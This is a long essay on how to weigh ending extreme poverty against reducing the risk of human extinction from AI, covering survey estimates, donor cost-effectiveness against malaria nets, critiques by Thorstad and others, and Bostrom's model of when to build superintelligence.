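A threshold looks more sensible, but it can make what you should do depend on whether you decide once or twice. Suppose preventing extinction outranks ending any amount of poverty only when it removes a risk of more than 1 per cent, and smaller risks are weighed in the ordinary way. Two AI systems each carry an independent 0.9 per cent risk of killing everyone. On Monday you can shut down one system or end extreme poverty in Africa. On Tuesday you can shut down the other or end extreme poverty in Asia. Each risk is below the threshold, and suppose that ending poverty wins both times. If you decide for both days together, shutting down both systems removes a risk of about 1.8 per cent, which is above the threshold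 and so outranks ending any amount of poverty.

Huemer makes the same point with two struggling artists whose individual chances of producing a masterpiece are just below the threshold. The problem also affects absolute moral prohibitions, as Smith and Jackson (2006) argued in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. In their example, a skier is about to kill several people, perhaps unintentionally, and you can stop him only by killing him. If it is always wrong to kill someone who poses a threat by accident, a threshold might let you shoot each of two such skiers considered separately, but not both together.

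An obvious fix is to apply the threshold to all your choices together. Huemer objects that if we must never knowingly punish the innocent, this would rule out almost any criminal justice system in a large society, because even very cautious courts will almost certainly convict somebody innocent over millions of verdicts. The fix works better for extinction, which can happen only once, so it makes sense to set a ceiling on the total risk. But a ceiling also gives odd results. With a ceiling of 1 per cent, cutting the world's total risk from 1.1 to 0.9 per cent would take priority over ending all poverty, but cutting it from 0.9 to 0.1 per cent might not, even though the second cut is four times as large.

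Another proposed fix is to cap the risk to each individual. Huemer imagines a soldier in a just war who could end it in several ways, each saving many more lives than it takes. If the cap is 10 per cent, he may not shoot one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian, but he may have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians, because nobody's risk is above 10 per cent. The cap also doesn't help with extinction, because each person's risk of dying in an extinction equals humanity's risk of going extinct.

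Arrhenius and Rabinowicz are more sympathetic to people who refuse to gamble. They think someone with a good life may reasonably refuse any risk of disaster, however small, when the potential gain is small. Someone who always refused could forgo a lot over a lifetime, but a decision can be reasonable on its own even if it would be unreasonable as a general policy. A defender of thresholds could say the same about Monday and Tuesday. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, also defends absolute moral constraints against the charge that they can't be applied to risk, and argues that people in the debate have conflated different types of theory.

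These replies may be enough to defend a rule against gambling with everyone's lives for trivial gains, but ending extreme poverty isn't a trivial gain. The four-step argument works only if it is reasonable to refuse a tiny risk even when refusing leaves 811 million people in poverty.

Huemer would replace lexical priority with a finite weight for every reason. If preventing certain extinction has a weight of W, removing a probability p of extinction has a weight of p × W. Suppose extinction is a million times as bad as extreme poverty. The extinction button then takes priority over the poverty button only when p is above one in a million. Someone who thinks extinction is uniquely terrible can choose a very large W but must specify its value.

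### Counting expected deaths

The simplest way to set the weights is to count deaths. Let the buttons work for one year, and suppose the poverty button prevents all 4.9 million deaths of children under five. With 8.3 billion people alive, the extinction button prevents p × 8.3 billion expected deaths. The two are equal when p is about 0.059 per cent, or one in 1,700. (With a population of 8.2 billion, the figure is 0.06 per cent, so newer population data make almost no difference.)

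This break-even risk has the same faults as the child-death count. If poverty caused only half of those deaths, the break-even risk would drop to about 0.03 per cent. Counting the older children and adults whom poverty kills would raise it.

Counting deaths also ignores how much life each person loses. Suppose, for illustration, that a young child who dies loses 65 years and the average person alive today would lose 40. Child deaths then take away 319 million years of life annually, and extinction would take away 332 billion, which raises the break-even risk to 0.096 per cent. Adding the harm to survivors raises it to 0.12 per cent if a year in extreme poverty is as bad as losing a tenth of a year of life, and to 0.22 per cent if it is as bad as losing half a year. So fairly ordinary disagreements about how to count can change the result about sevenfold.

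If 4.9 million children would otherwise die each year for fifty years, a poverty button that worked permanently would save 245 million, and the extinction button would have to remove a total risk of about 3 per cent to match it. So we can't compare a forecast of extinction risk with the break-even risk until we know how many years the forecast covers.

### How likely is extinction?

In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some were asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent, both with no time limit and for the next 100 years. Another group was asked how likely such an outcome was to result from our inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10 per cent, even though losing control is only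 one way AI advances could cause it. If asking about a narrower event can double the answer, the exact figures don't mean much. All the versions included disempowerment, so the answers overstate the probability of extinction alone.

In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute the year before, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events, exchanged arguments for months but still disagreed widely. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Extinction was defined as fewer than 5,000 people being left.

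The table shows each answer as a yearly risk, spread evenly over the period it covers, for comparison with the break-even risk of 0.059 per cent a year.

| Who gave the estimate | Median | Period | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (includes disempowerment) | 5% | 100 years | 0.051% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | 3% | to 2100 | 0.039% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | 0.38% | to 2100 | 0.005% |

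Musk and Amodei gave much higher figures in 2025, but without an end date. If Musk's 20 per cent covered the next fifty years, it would be about 0.45 per cent a year. The public seems no less worried than the researchers, since the Americans in Coleman and colleagues' survey gave the same median, though for extinction from any cause.

The researchers' median is therefore slightly below the break-even risk, while the superforecasters' is about a twelfth of it. If we count only deaths and believe the researchers, extreme poverty and extinction from AI are roughly equal problems. That conclusion is not a false equivalence, but its numbers might be wrong. For example, if the researchers' entire 5 per cent risk fell within the next twenty years, the annual risk would be more than four times the break-even figure. The survey and the tournament are also several years old, and AI has changed a great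 deal since then, so they are better evidence of how much informed people disagree than of how large the risk is now.

### Can the numbers bear this weight?

Arvind Narayanan, one of Lazar's co-authors, and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that nobody has a sound way to estimate such a probability. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they can count craters and track orbits. For AI there are no past extinctions to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so forecasters can only express their intuitions as numbers. Some forecasters are good at predicting elections or wars, but we can't check whether that skill carries over to extinction. If one forecaster puts the risk at 0.005 per cent a year and another at 0.05 per cent, both expect us to survive this year, and if we do, we still won't know whose estimate was closer.

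The respondents' answers may also be unreliable. Knowing how to build AI doesn't make researchers experts on whether humanity could survive it. Most of the researchers AI Impacts invited didn't reply, and those who did may have been more worried than the rest.

The critics could add that multiplication hides the guesswork. Multiplying 0.051 per cent by 8.3 billion people gives about 4.2 million expected deaths a year, which seems close to the 4.9 million children who died in 2024. But the children's deaths happened, while the 4.2 million figure depends on an opinion about how likely extinction is.

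The philosopher Alice Crary raises a deeper objection in her criticism of effective altruism, which tries to do the most good, and longtermism, which tries to protect the far future. She thinks that weighing quantities of good impartially leaves out the institutions and political struggles that explain why people suffer. On a view like hers, it is a mistake even to ask whether 811 million poor people outweigh a 0.05 per cent risk of extinction, because the question treats poverty as a quantity and ignores the particular people and institutions that sustain it.

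Musk's estimate of the extinction risk, spread over fifty years, is about 90 times the superforecasters'. The break-even risk lies between the two, so the choice between ending extreme poverty and removing the extinction risk depends on which estimate is closer to the truth.

But not knowing p is no reason to treat it as zero. If engineers couldn't tell whether a bridge would collapse, we wouldn't treat it as safe. Someone who chooses the poverty button because it will prevent more deaths is assuming that p is below the break-even risk of one in 1,700, and a critic who says that nobody knows p can't also claim to know that. Crary's objection doesn't remove the problem either, because a government that understands exactly why people are poor still has to decide how much to spend on other dangers.

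This reply shows that we shouldn't ignore extinction, but not that preventing it should come first. When the odds are unknown, choosing a certain benefit can be reasonable, just as many people would rather bet on a fair coin than on drawing a red ball from an urn whose contents they don't know. And if being unable to rule out a catastrophe were enough to make preventing it the top priority, every imaginable catastrophe would qualify, so the case for prioritizing AI risk has to rest on specific reasons to think AI is dangerous.

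### When tiny probabilities are enough

Some people who want to prevent extinction think the exact probability hardly matters, because far more than 8.3 billion lives are at stake. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, cite Bostrom's estimate that our civilisation could support at least 10^32 century-long lives if it settled the stars. Some further-loss theorists think a life that never happens is as great a loss as a life cut short. On that view, the break-even risk falls from one in 1,700 to about one in 2 × 10^25. Even the superforecasters' estimate is far above that, so removing the extinction risk would be far better than ending extreme poverty.

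Many people distrust any argument in which such a tiny chance outweighs helping people for certain. But Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have used another series of small steps to show that this conclusion is hard to avoid. Suppose you can save one life for certain, or ten lives with a probability of 99.9 per cent. The gamble looks much better. Now suppose you can again multiply the number of lives by ten by reducing the probability to 99.9 per cent of what it was. That looks better too. After 10,000 such trades, the chance of saving anyone is about one in 22,000, though the number you might save has 10,001 digits.

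If you find that reckless, you have to either refuse one of the trades or deny that "better than" is transitive. Refusing a trade means turning down ten times as many lives to avoid a very slight fall in the probability. Beckstead and Thomas call theories that permit this "timid".

Hayden Wilkinson defends the gamble. In his main example, $2,000 could either save one person from malaria for certain or fund speculative physics with a tiny chance of eventually creating an enormous number of happy lives. He thinks funding the physics can be the better choice, because theories that always reject such gambles have consequences that are even harder to accept. For example, they can make our choices depend on how many people lived well in some ancient civilisation that we cannot affect.

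Wilkinson may be right that every theory has serious drawbacks, but accepting the gamble doesn't guarantee that preventing extinction remains the top priority. If tiny chances of vast benefits always take priority, then work on AI safety must give way to any project that offers an even tinier chance of a sufficiently larger benefit. Someone could always propose such a project, and we would have no evidence to test it with.

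These enormous numbers also come from adding up welfare across people, which some theories reject. In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, 10 billion people each have a welfare of 1, and we can either raise everyone's welfare to 2 or create new people with a welfare of 1.5. Raising everyone adds 10 billion to total welfare, so creating more than about 6.7 billion people would add more. But if we go by average welfare, raising everyone is always better, because it brings the average to 2, while creating new people keeps it below 1.5. On the average view, then, a huge future doesn't automatically matter more than improving the lives of people today.

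But Tarsney and Thomas point out that the average should include everyone who exists whatever we choose, including past people and animals. Suppose there are 10 trillion of these other beings, each with a welfare of 0, and that we could create 100 billion new people. Raising the welfare of the original 10 billion people gives an average of about 0.002, while creating the new people gives about 0.016, so creating people is better, as it is on the total view.

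The reason is that adding a few individuals to a very large background population hardly changes its size. If the background average is z and we add n individuals with an average welfare of x, the overall average changes by roughly n × (x − z) divided by the size of the background population, so the best option is the one with the largest n × (x − z). This is the sum, over the added individuals, of the amount by which each person's welfare exceeds the background average.

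Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population is much larger than the number of people alive now, and large enough to make avoiding existential catastrophe substantially more important on the average view. They are more tentative about theories on which extra lives matter less as the population grows. They also show that several theories that value equality come to resemble one that adds up everyone's welfare but gives extra weight to the worst off. Such a theory would give more weight to helping the poorest people, but a moderate extra weight would make little difference against numbers like 10^32.

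The result depends on how well animals live. If the background average were 1.7 instead of 0, adding people with a welfare of 1.5 would lower the overall average, and a long future full of such people would count as a loss. Anyone who cares about average welfare would therefore need to know something about the lives of fish and insects before choosing a button.

Tarsney and Thomas discuss theories that rank whole populations, so their argument doesn't apply to someone who refuses to combine different people's welfare at all. A contractualist who compares complaints one at a time can reject arguments based on either the 10^32 future lives or the 4.2 million expected deaths.

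## A donor's choice between malaria nets and AI safety

A real donor with a million dollars can only slightly reduce extreme poverty or the risk that AI will kill everyone, so the donor has to ask how much the money would reduce each.

### What one more dollar does

We would die without water, but a glass of it costs almost nothing because most people who could pay for it already have plenty. Economists explain this with marginal value, the value of one more unit beyond what people already have. Marginal value matters for donations too, because if other donors have already paid for the best work on a terrible problem, your dollar goes to the work they passed over.

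80,000 Hours breaks this down into three factors:

good done per dollar = (good done by solving 1 per cent of the problem) × (percentage of the problem solved by a 1 per cent increase in spending) × (percentage increase in spending from one dollar)

Only the first factor depends on how bad the problem is. Suppose one problem is a thousand times as bad as another, but the worse problem already receives twenty times as much money, and the same percentage increase in spending solves only a hundredth as large a share of it. A dollar given to the worse problem then does half as much good. So even someone who is sure that extinction would be a thousand times as bad as extreme poverty doesn't know from that alone where to send a donation.

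### A million dollars

If it costs $5,000 to save a life with malaria nets, a million dollars saves 200 people. To prevent as many expected deaths among the 8.3 billion people now alive, the same gift to AI safety must cut the chance of extinction by 200 ÷ 8.3 billion, or about 1 in 41 million. For example, it would have to reduce a 5 per cent risk to about 4.9999976 per cent.

The required reduction in risk seems very small, but a million dollars is also very little compared with the problem. At the same rate, removing one percentage point of risk would cost $415 billion. A similar calculation in a 2021 newsletter from 80,000 Hours gave $234 billion, because it used a lower cost per life and a smaller population. The newsletter's author guessed that the first percentage point might cost only $10 billion, and the next one more than $100 billion.

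The figure for nets comes from GiveWell, a non-profit that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. The table shows what a million dollars would have to achieve in AI safety to match each programme, based on the 2022 to 2024 averages in GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*.

| Programme | Cost per life saved | Lives saved by $1 million | Matching cut in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
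| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 | 286 | 1 in 29 million |
| Medicine to prevent malaria | $4,000 | 250 | 1 in 33 million |
| Cash incentives for childhood vaccines | $4,500 | 222 | 1 in 37 million |
| Malaria nets | $5,500 | 182 | 1 in 46 million |

A more recent grant falls within this range. In August 2026 the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (2026) announced that it and GiveWell would spend $276 million on about 90 million nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects the grant to prevent roughly 67,000 deaths, or about $4,100 per death prevented.

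A net costs about $6, but it takes hundreds of nets to prevent one death because most people who sleep under a net would have survived without it. Saving a life therefore costs far more than the $10 suggested by a charity that GiveWell (2017) discusses, which used to advertise that a $10 net could save a life. GiveWell also calls its cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough" and warns donors not to take them literally. Still, the most expensive programme in the table costs only 1.6 times as much per life as the cheapest. Even if all four figures were wrong by a factor of two, the error would be small compared with the uncertainty about AI safety.

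### What a million dollars does for AI safety

Several years ago, 80,000 Hours estimated that spending another $100 million a year could reduce the risk from AI by 1 per cent. If that spending lasts thirty years, it totals $3 billion. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at 10 per cent. Reducing that risk by 1 per cent lowers it by 0.1 percentage points, which prevents 8 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. The cost is $375 for each death prevented, which makes AI safety about fifteen times as cost-effective as nets, even without counting future people.

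It's unclear whether 80,000 Hours meant 1 per cent of the risk or one percentage point. If it meant a percentage point, the cost falls from $375 to about $38. The next table starts from $375 and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Range | Cost per expected death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI kills everyone | 10% (Ord) to 0.38% (superforecasters) | $375 to $9,900 |
| Share of that risk removed by $3 billion | 10% to 0.01% | $38 to $37,500 |

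The second range is only an illustration, but nobody has evidence that would rule out either end. The answer can therefore change about a thousandfold depending on how much a donation reduces the risk. It changes by a factor of 26 depending on the probability of extinction, and hardly at all with the cost of nets. A donor would learn more from finding out how much a donation reduces the risk than from the much-debated question of how likely extinction is.

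The $375 estimate also favours AI safety in two ways. Ord's 10 per cent includes catastrophes that leave people alive, and it covers a whole century. Extinction in 2090 would take fewer years of life from people alive today than extinction in 2030, because by 2090 many of them will have died of other causes and most of the rest will be old. This difference in timing matters much less if most of the risk falls within the next two decades.

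Without evidence of what it costs to reduce existential risk, some calculations use what funders would be willing to pay. Funders have proposed paying between $100 million and $1 billion to cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points, which comes to between $125 and $1,250 per life. But their willingness to pay these amounts doesn't show that the reduction can be achieved for that much.

When estimates are rough, donors who choose the project that looks best are also likely to overestimate how much good it does. Suppose a hundred safety projects all really cost $10,000 per life saved, but any estimate may be ten times too high or too low. The project that looks best will then seem to cost about $1,000 per life saved, and a donor who picks it will expect it to do ten times as much good as it really does. Estimates for nets can be wrong too, but they are based on many trials, so the errors are likely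 to be much smaller.

### The effect of other people's money

The 80,000 Hours estimate dates from when few people funded AI safety. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the grantmaker committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

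People who model this work sometimes assume logarithmic returns, which means each doubling of spending removes the same amount of risk. Going from $100 million to $200 million then achieves as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion, so a dollar does a tenth as much good at the higher level. If Coefficient Giving's spending is representative of the field, a dollar in 2026 does about a sixth as much good as one did in 2024. That would raise the $375 estimate to $2,250, which is still cheaper than nets. If we also replace Ord's 10 per cent with the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey, the estimate rises to $4,500, in the middle of GiveWell's range.

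Returns may not fall this quickly. A new field can lack trained people and ideas at first, and money spent training researchers can make later donations more useful. More capable AI systems also give researchers more to test. But a donor can't assume that the next million dollars will do as much as the first.

Extra money also does less good per dollar in global health as funding grows. GiveWell measures programmes against a benchmark based on giving cash to people in poverty. It used to fund only programmes that it expected to do at least eight times as much good per dollar as the benchmark, but in 2026 it lowered the minimum to six times because it expected to have more money. A programme at the new minimum costs a third more for the same amount of good as one at the old minimum. This is a fairly gentle decline in good per dollar, given that GiveWell (2026) expects to grant more than twice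 as much money this year as in 2025.

### What governments should pay

Economists usually judge how much a government should spend on safety by how much people will pay to reduce their own risk of dying. If 1,000 people will each pay $10,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, together they will pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. This amount is called the value of a statistical life, and American officials use a figure of about $10 million when they evaluate road improvements or pollution rules.

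*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this to AI. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's annual output per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending about 5 per cent of GDP every year, depending on how well the spending works. Jones adds that during the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in reduced economic activity to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

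Jones then builds a fuller model and finds that, for most of the assumptions he tries, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified even if future generations count for nothing. The Australian Treasury's public lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026) gives his baseline result as above 8 per cent of GDP for people who care only about themselves. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say precisely what the right number was.

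In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They think arguments based on future generations go too far, because these would require people today to make extreme sacrifices for small reductions in risk. A democratic government can't make policy on that basis, but it can protect its own citizens at a price they would be willing to pay.

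These arguments give governments a good reason to spend more on AI safety, but the standard for a donor is much higher. Suppose a safety programme only just passes the government's test by preventing one expected American death for every $10 million. Extinction would kill everyone, and only about one person in 24 is American, so the same $10 million prevents about 24 expected deaths worldwide, at about $410,000 each. Nets save a life for $5,500. A programme can therefore be worth its cost to American taxpayers and still do less than a seventieth as much good per dollar as nets.

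The Australian lecture also offers an explanation of why governments spend so little on AI safety. If one country makes AI safer, every other country benefits without paying, so each has a reason to wait for the others. This supports the idea that AI safety is neglected and that extra money could do a lot of good. But the families who need nets are also easy to neglect, since they have little money and can't vote in the countries that give aid.

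The lecture calls the loss of the species different "in kind" from even very large temporary losses, much as the second step of the four-step argument does. However, it measures welfare with a formula that gives extinction a limited cost:

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt

Here u(c_t) is the welfare people get from what they consume at time t, and S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. The rate ρ reduces the weight of later years, and E is the average over possible futures. If welfare would otherwise stay constant and ρ is 2 per cent, extinction today is as bad as losing fifty years of present welfare. A lower ρ makes the loss larger, but the loss is finite unless ρ is zero and the future never ends.

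### When future people count

The million-dollar example and Jones's result count only people who already exist. Many supporters of AI safety also count future people, so a donation can match malaria nets with a far smaller reduction in extinction risk. If extinction would also prevent 10^16 future lives, the figure Bostrom called conservative, a million dollars has to cut the risk by only 1 in 50 trillion to match 200 lives saved now.

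In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that calculations like this greatly overstate what a donor can achieve. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that future lives count in full and that adding up everyone's welfare is the right method. He objects to how people estimate the number of future lives a donation protects.

The first mistake is to confuse the total risk over all of history with the risk in one period. Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives comes from a billion people living on Earth for a billion years. He calculated that lowering the total risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. But a billion years is ten million centuries, and for humanity to have even a millionth of a percentage point chance of surviving them all, the risk per century must be only about two in a million. Many of the people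 who worry about extinction put the risk this century at 15 to 20 per cent. The seemingly tiny reduction would therefore require making every century roughly 100,000 times safer than they think this one is. A donor may be able to reduce the risk this century but has hardly any control over the risk in the year 500,000.

The second mistake is to ignore background risk, the chance that something other than AI wipes out humanity. If humanity survives AI, an engineered pandemic could still wipe it out a century later. With a total risk of 20 per cent per century, humanity would survive only about four more centuries on average, however long the Earth stays habitable.

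Thorstad shows how much this matters by reworking a published estimate for biosecurity. The estimate assumed that $250 billion would remove 1 per cent of the risk of a biological catastrophe, and that Earth would otherwise support ten billion people at a time for a million years. If that risk is 2 per cent per century, saving a year of life costs 12.5 cents. When Thorstad includes a total risk of 20 per cent per century from all causes, the cost rises to $50. When he also assumes that the money lowers the risk only in this century, it rises to $250. The best health charities save a year of life for about $100, so a programme that looked 800 times better than theirs is less than half as good under these assumptions. The same arithmetic applies to AI.

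If the world stays very dangerous, there is less future to protect, so the argument from future lives for preventing extinction gets weaker. Yet people who want to convince others that extinction matters often argue that the world is very dangerous.

Thorstad's third correction concerns population. Estimates like Bostrom's are based on how many people the Earth could support, while demographers estimate how many there are likely to be. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, compared with more than five in 1965, and birth rates in most rich countries have for decades been too low to keep the population steady. Demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 and then fall. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if birth rates settle at the low levels they expect.

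If we accept that projection and count future lives in full, extinction would end or prevent up to 38 billion lives, including our own. A million dollars would then have to cut the risk by about 1 in 190 million to match 200 lives saved now. Counting future people would make AI safety almost five times as valuable, which is a big difference to a donor but far smaller than the million-fold difference Bostrom's number implies.

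The main reply to Thorstad is what Ord and others call the time of perils. On this view, we live in an unusually dangerous period, and the risk will drop to a very low level if we get through it. If it fell to 0.01 per cent per century after this one, humanity could expect about 10,000 more centuries instead of four, and protecting this century would again be enormously valuable. AI may fit this pattern better than nuclear weapons do. A nuclear war could happen in any century as long as the weapons exist, but the move to AI systems more capable than people might happen only once. If it went well, those systems might also help us prevent other disasters.

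Thorstad agrees that the time of perils hypothesis would rescue the argument but doubts that it is true. His doubt seems reasonable, because the risk would have to fall a long way and stay low through thousands of centuries of new inventions. But a donor needn't be sure of the hypothesis, because even a 1 per cent chance that it is true would add about 100 expected centuries to humanity's future, far more than the four we could expect without it.

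Supporters can make the same argument about population. A 1 per cent chance of ten billion people per century for the next 10,000 centuries would add a trillion expected lives, over thirty times as many as Geruso and Spears project. Thorstad accepts that population forecasts may be wrong, but he points out that even a less gloomy forecast falls far short of a full Earth for a million years. The case then depends again on small chances of very large futures, so a donor who distrusts such gambles has little reason to change their mind.

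### Whether safety work makes us safer

Money spent on AI safety might do nothing to reduce the risk, or might even increase it, although we have so far assumed that it helps at least a little. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems with human feedback, partly because they wanted systems to do what people intend. The method later helped turn language models into popular products such as ChatGPT, which drew much more money into building powerful AI. People worried about safety also founded OpenAI and Anthropic, which now compete to build the most capable systems.

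It is hard to say whether these efforts made the world safer overall. Without them, less careful companies might be in the lead. But this uncertainty can make a donation less valuable even if the donor is fairly optimistic. Suppose a project has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. On average, it lowers the risk by only a fifth as much as a project certain to lower it by that amount. At 51 and 49 per cent, the figure is a fiftieth. If harm is more likely than benefit, the project raises the risk on average, so the donor should keep the money.

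Testing a finished AI system for dangerous behaviour seems safer to fund than inventing a better way to train one, because it is less likely to speed up AI development, though even good tests could give a company false confidence. A donor can also ask what would count as failure and when anyone would notice. Surveyors go from house to house to see whether people still have their nets and use them, and researchers have measured how many deaths nets prevent, but nobody can run a trial to see whether an AI safety grant prevented extinction.

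Thorstad argues that if researchers overlooked three factors that change the value of preventing extinction so much, there are probably others they haven't noticed. Philosophers call this kind of problem cluelessness, because we can't foresee most of what our actions will eventually cause. It applies to nets too, since a child who survives may have descendants who affect the world for centuries. But a donor to nets can be confident of at least one large benefit, a child's survival, whatever happens later.

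### Whether the two causes compete

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested critics' complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from more pressing harms. In three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, participants saw news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants remained more concerned about present harms than about extinction.

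This is good evidence against a simple version of the complaint, in which every minute of worry about extinction replaces a minute of worry about something else. It is weaker evidence about poverty, because both kinds of harm in the experiments came from AI, and reading about one danger of a technology may remind people of its others. We also can't learn from an experiment what donors or ministers do with their budgets over several years.

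Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of both causes, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's programmes from $175 million to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). Its spending on AI safety was growing to a similar size at the same time, so in 2026 more money for one cause did not mean less for the other.

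That happened mainly because the funder expected to have much more money in future, and it warns that this money may never arrive. If the total had been fixed, every extra dollar for AI safety would have had to come from somewhere else. Even now, a billion dollars spent on AI safety could instead save about 180,000 lives at what it costs to save a life with nets, though that cost would rise as the best opportunities ran out.

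Rapid progress in AI can also be a reason to give to the poor sooner. Coefficient Giving named it as a secondary reason to speed up its health spending. If advanced AI goes well, the world might become so rich that far fewer people need help, and money saved for later would do less good than money spent now.

A single decision by a rich country's government to cut foreign aid is a bigger threat to health programmes, including malaria nets, than everything that private donors give to AI safety. Governments made such cuts in 2025, and GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) describes 25 grants, worth $53 million, for the urgent needs that resulted. More than half of that money went to preventing malaria.

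A funder this large has good reason to support both causes even if it thinks one is better. Suppose both have logarithmic returns, so that spending x on nets does a × ln x of good and spending y on AI safety does b × ln y. The next dollar then does a/x of good if spent on nets and b/y if spent on AI safety. The funder does the most good when these are equal, so x/y should equal a/b. If b is twice as large as a, AI safety should get two thirds of the money and nets one third. If a and b are equal, the funder should split its money evenly, even if it thinks extinction would be far worse.

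Someone with a thousand dollars is in a different position, because such a small gift hardly changes how much good the next dollar does in either field. If she only wants to do the most expected good, she should give the whole amount to whichever cause she currently thinks is better. She might still divide it because she is unsure which moral view is right and wants to give a share to each one she finds plausible. Coefficient Giving calls this "worldview diversification", and one of its leaders sees it as a modest extra reason to fund GiveWell's programmes. Splitting the money also protects her from finding out that all of it went to a project that made AI more dangerous. But if she was right about the better cause, she will have done less good than she could have.

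AI safety and malaria nets together receive a very small share of the world's output, so governments could spend more on both without taking money from either. Ord has suggested that the world should spend about 1 per cent of its output on reducing existential risk. That would be more than a trillion dollars a year, roughly a thousand times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. It would be very hard to spend that much well, and the last dollars would do far less than the first.

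## Building advanced AI sooner to end poverty

Some people want to build advanced AI sooner because it might cure diseases and end poverty, and they think these benefits justify some risk that it kills everyone. This argument requires weighing the lives of the poor directly against a chance of extinction. A donor can split her money between malaria nets and AI safety, but a decision about when to build advanced AI can't be split that way.

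### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to heart surgery. The patient might die during surgery, but she will die soon without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone alive now will be dead within a century. Superintelligence might kill us all, but it might also cure our diseases and reverse ageing, so refusing to build it isn't safe either.

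The argument takes a person-affecting view and counts only people who already exist. Suppose they have L0 years left on average without superintelligence and L1 years if it goes well, and that launching it now carries a probability p of killing everyone at once. Launching gives them (1 − p) × L1 years on average, so it lengthens their lives if

(1 − p) × L1 > L0, or p < 1 − L0/L1

Bostrom sets L0 at 40 and L1 at 1,400. He bases L1 on healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, who have about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying each year. Someone whose risk stayed at that level would live on average for about 1/0.0007 years, or roughly 1,400. With these values, launching lengthens the average life unless the risk of extinction is above 97 per cent.

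The table shows how the limit changes with more modest hopes and with a better quality of life after the launch. The rows for 1,400 and 60 years are Bostrom's, and the others use the same formula.

| Years left if AI goes well | Highest risk, life no better | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 50 | 20% | 60% | 92% |
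| 42 | 4.8% | 52.4% | 90.5% |

If the risk is 5 per cent, as the median AI researcher estimated in 2023, the argument requires an average gain of just over two years of life, so it doesn't depend on anyone living for a thousand years.

The simplest model treats every year of life as equally valuable. It therefore rates a coin toss between doubling your remaining years and dying today as no better or worse than keeping the years you have, yet few people would take that bet. Bostrom accepts this and adds a version in which extra years matter less the more you have. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he also said that it would be misleading to call a 97 per cent risk acceptable based on the simplest model.

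### How long to wait

We can also launch advanced AI later, after safety researchers have reduced the risk. Suppose the risk is now 20 per cent and each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Waiting a year lowers it by 2 percentage points. But in Bostrom's model each of us has a 1 in 40 chance of dying during that year. Since a launch now would have an 80 per cent chance of success, waiting also takes away about a 2 per cent chance of a much longer life for each person (0.8 × 2.5 per cent). The gain and the loss are almost equal, and the best wait in the model is eight months.

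The general formula for the best delay, t*, is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

Here p0 is the risk today and r is the rate at which research shrinks it. The yearly chance of dying is m0 (1/40) before a launch and m1 (1/1,400) after a successful one. If the formula gives a negative number, the model says to launch at once. These are some of the results:

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% |
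|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

In the model, waiting is pointless if safety research progresses very slowly, and a short wait is enough if it progresses very quickly. But launching at the optimal time can still carry an alarming risk. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the optimal time to launch is as soon as the chance of killing everyone falls to 18.6 per cent.

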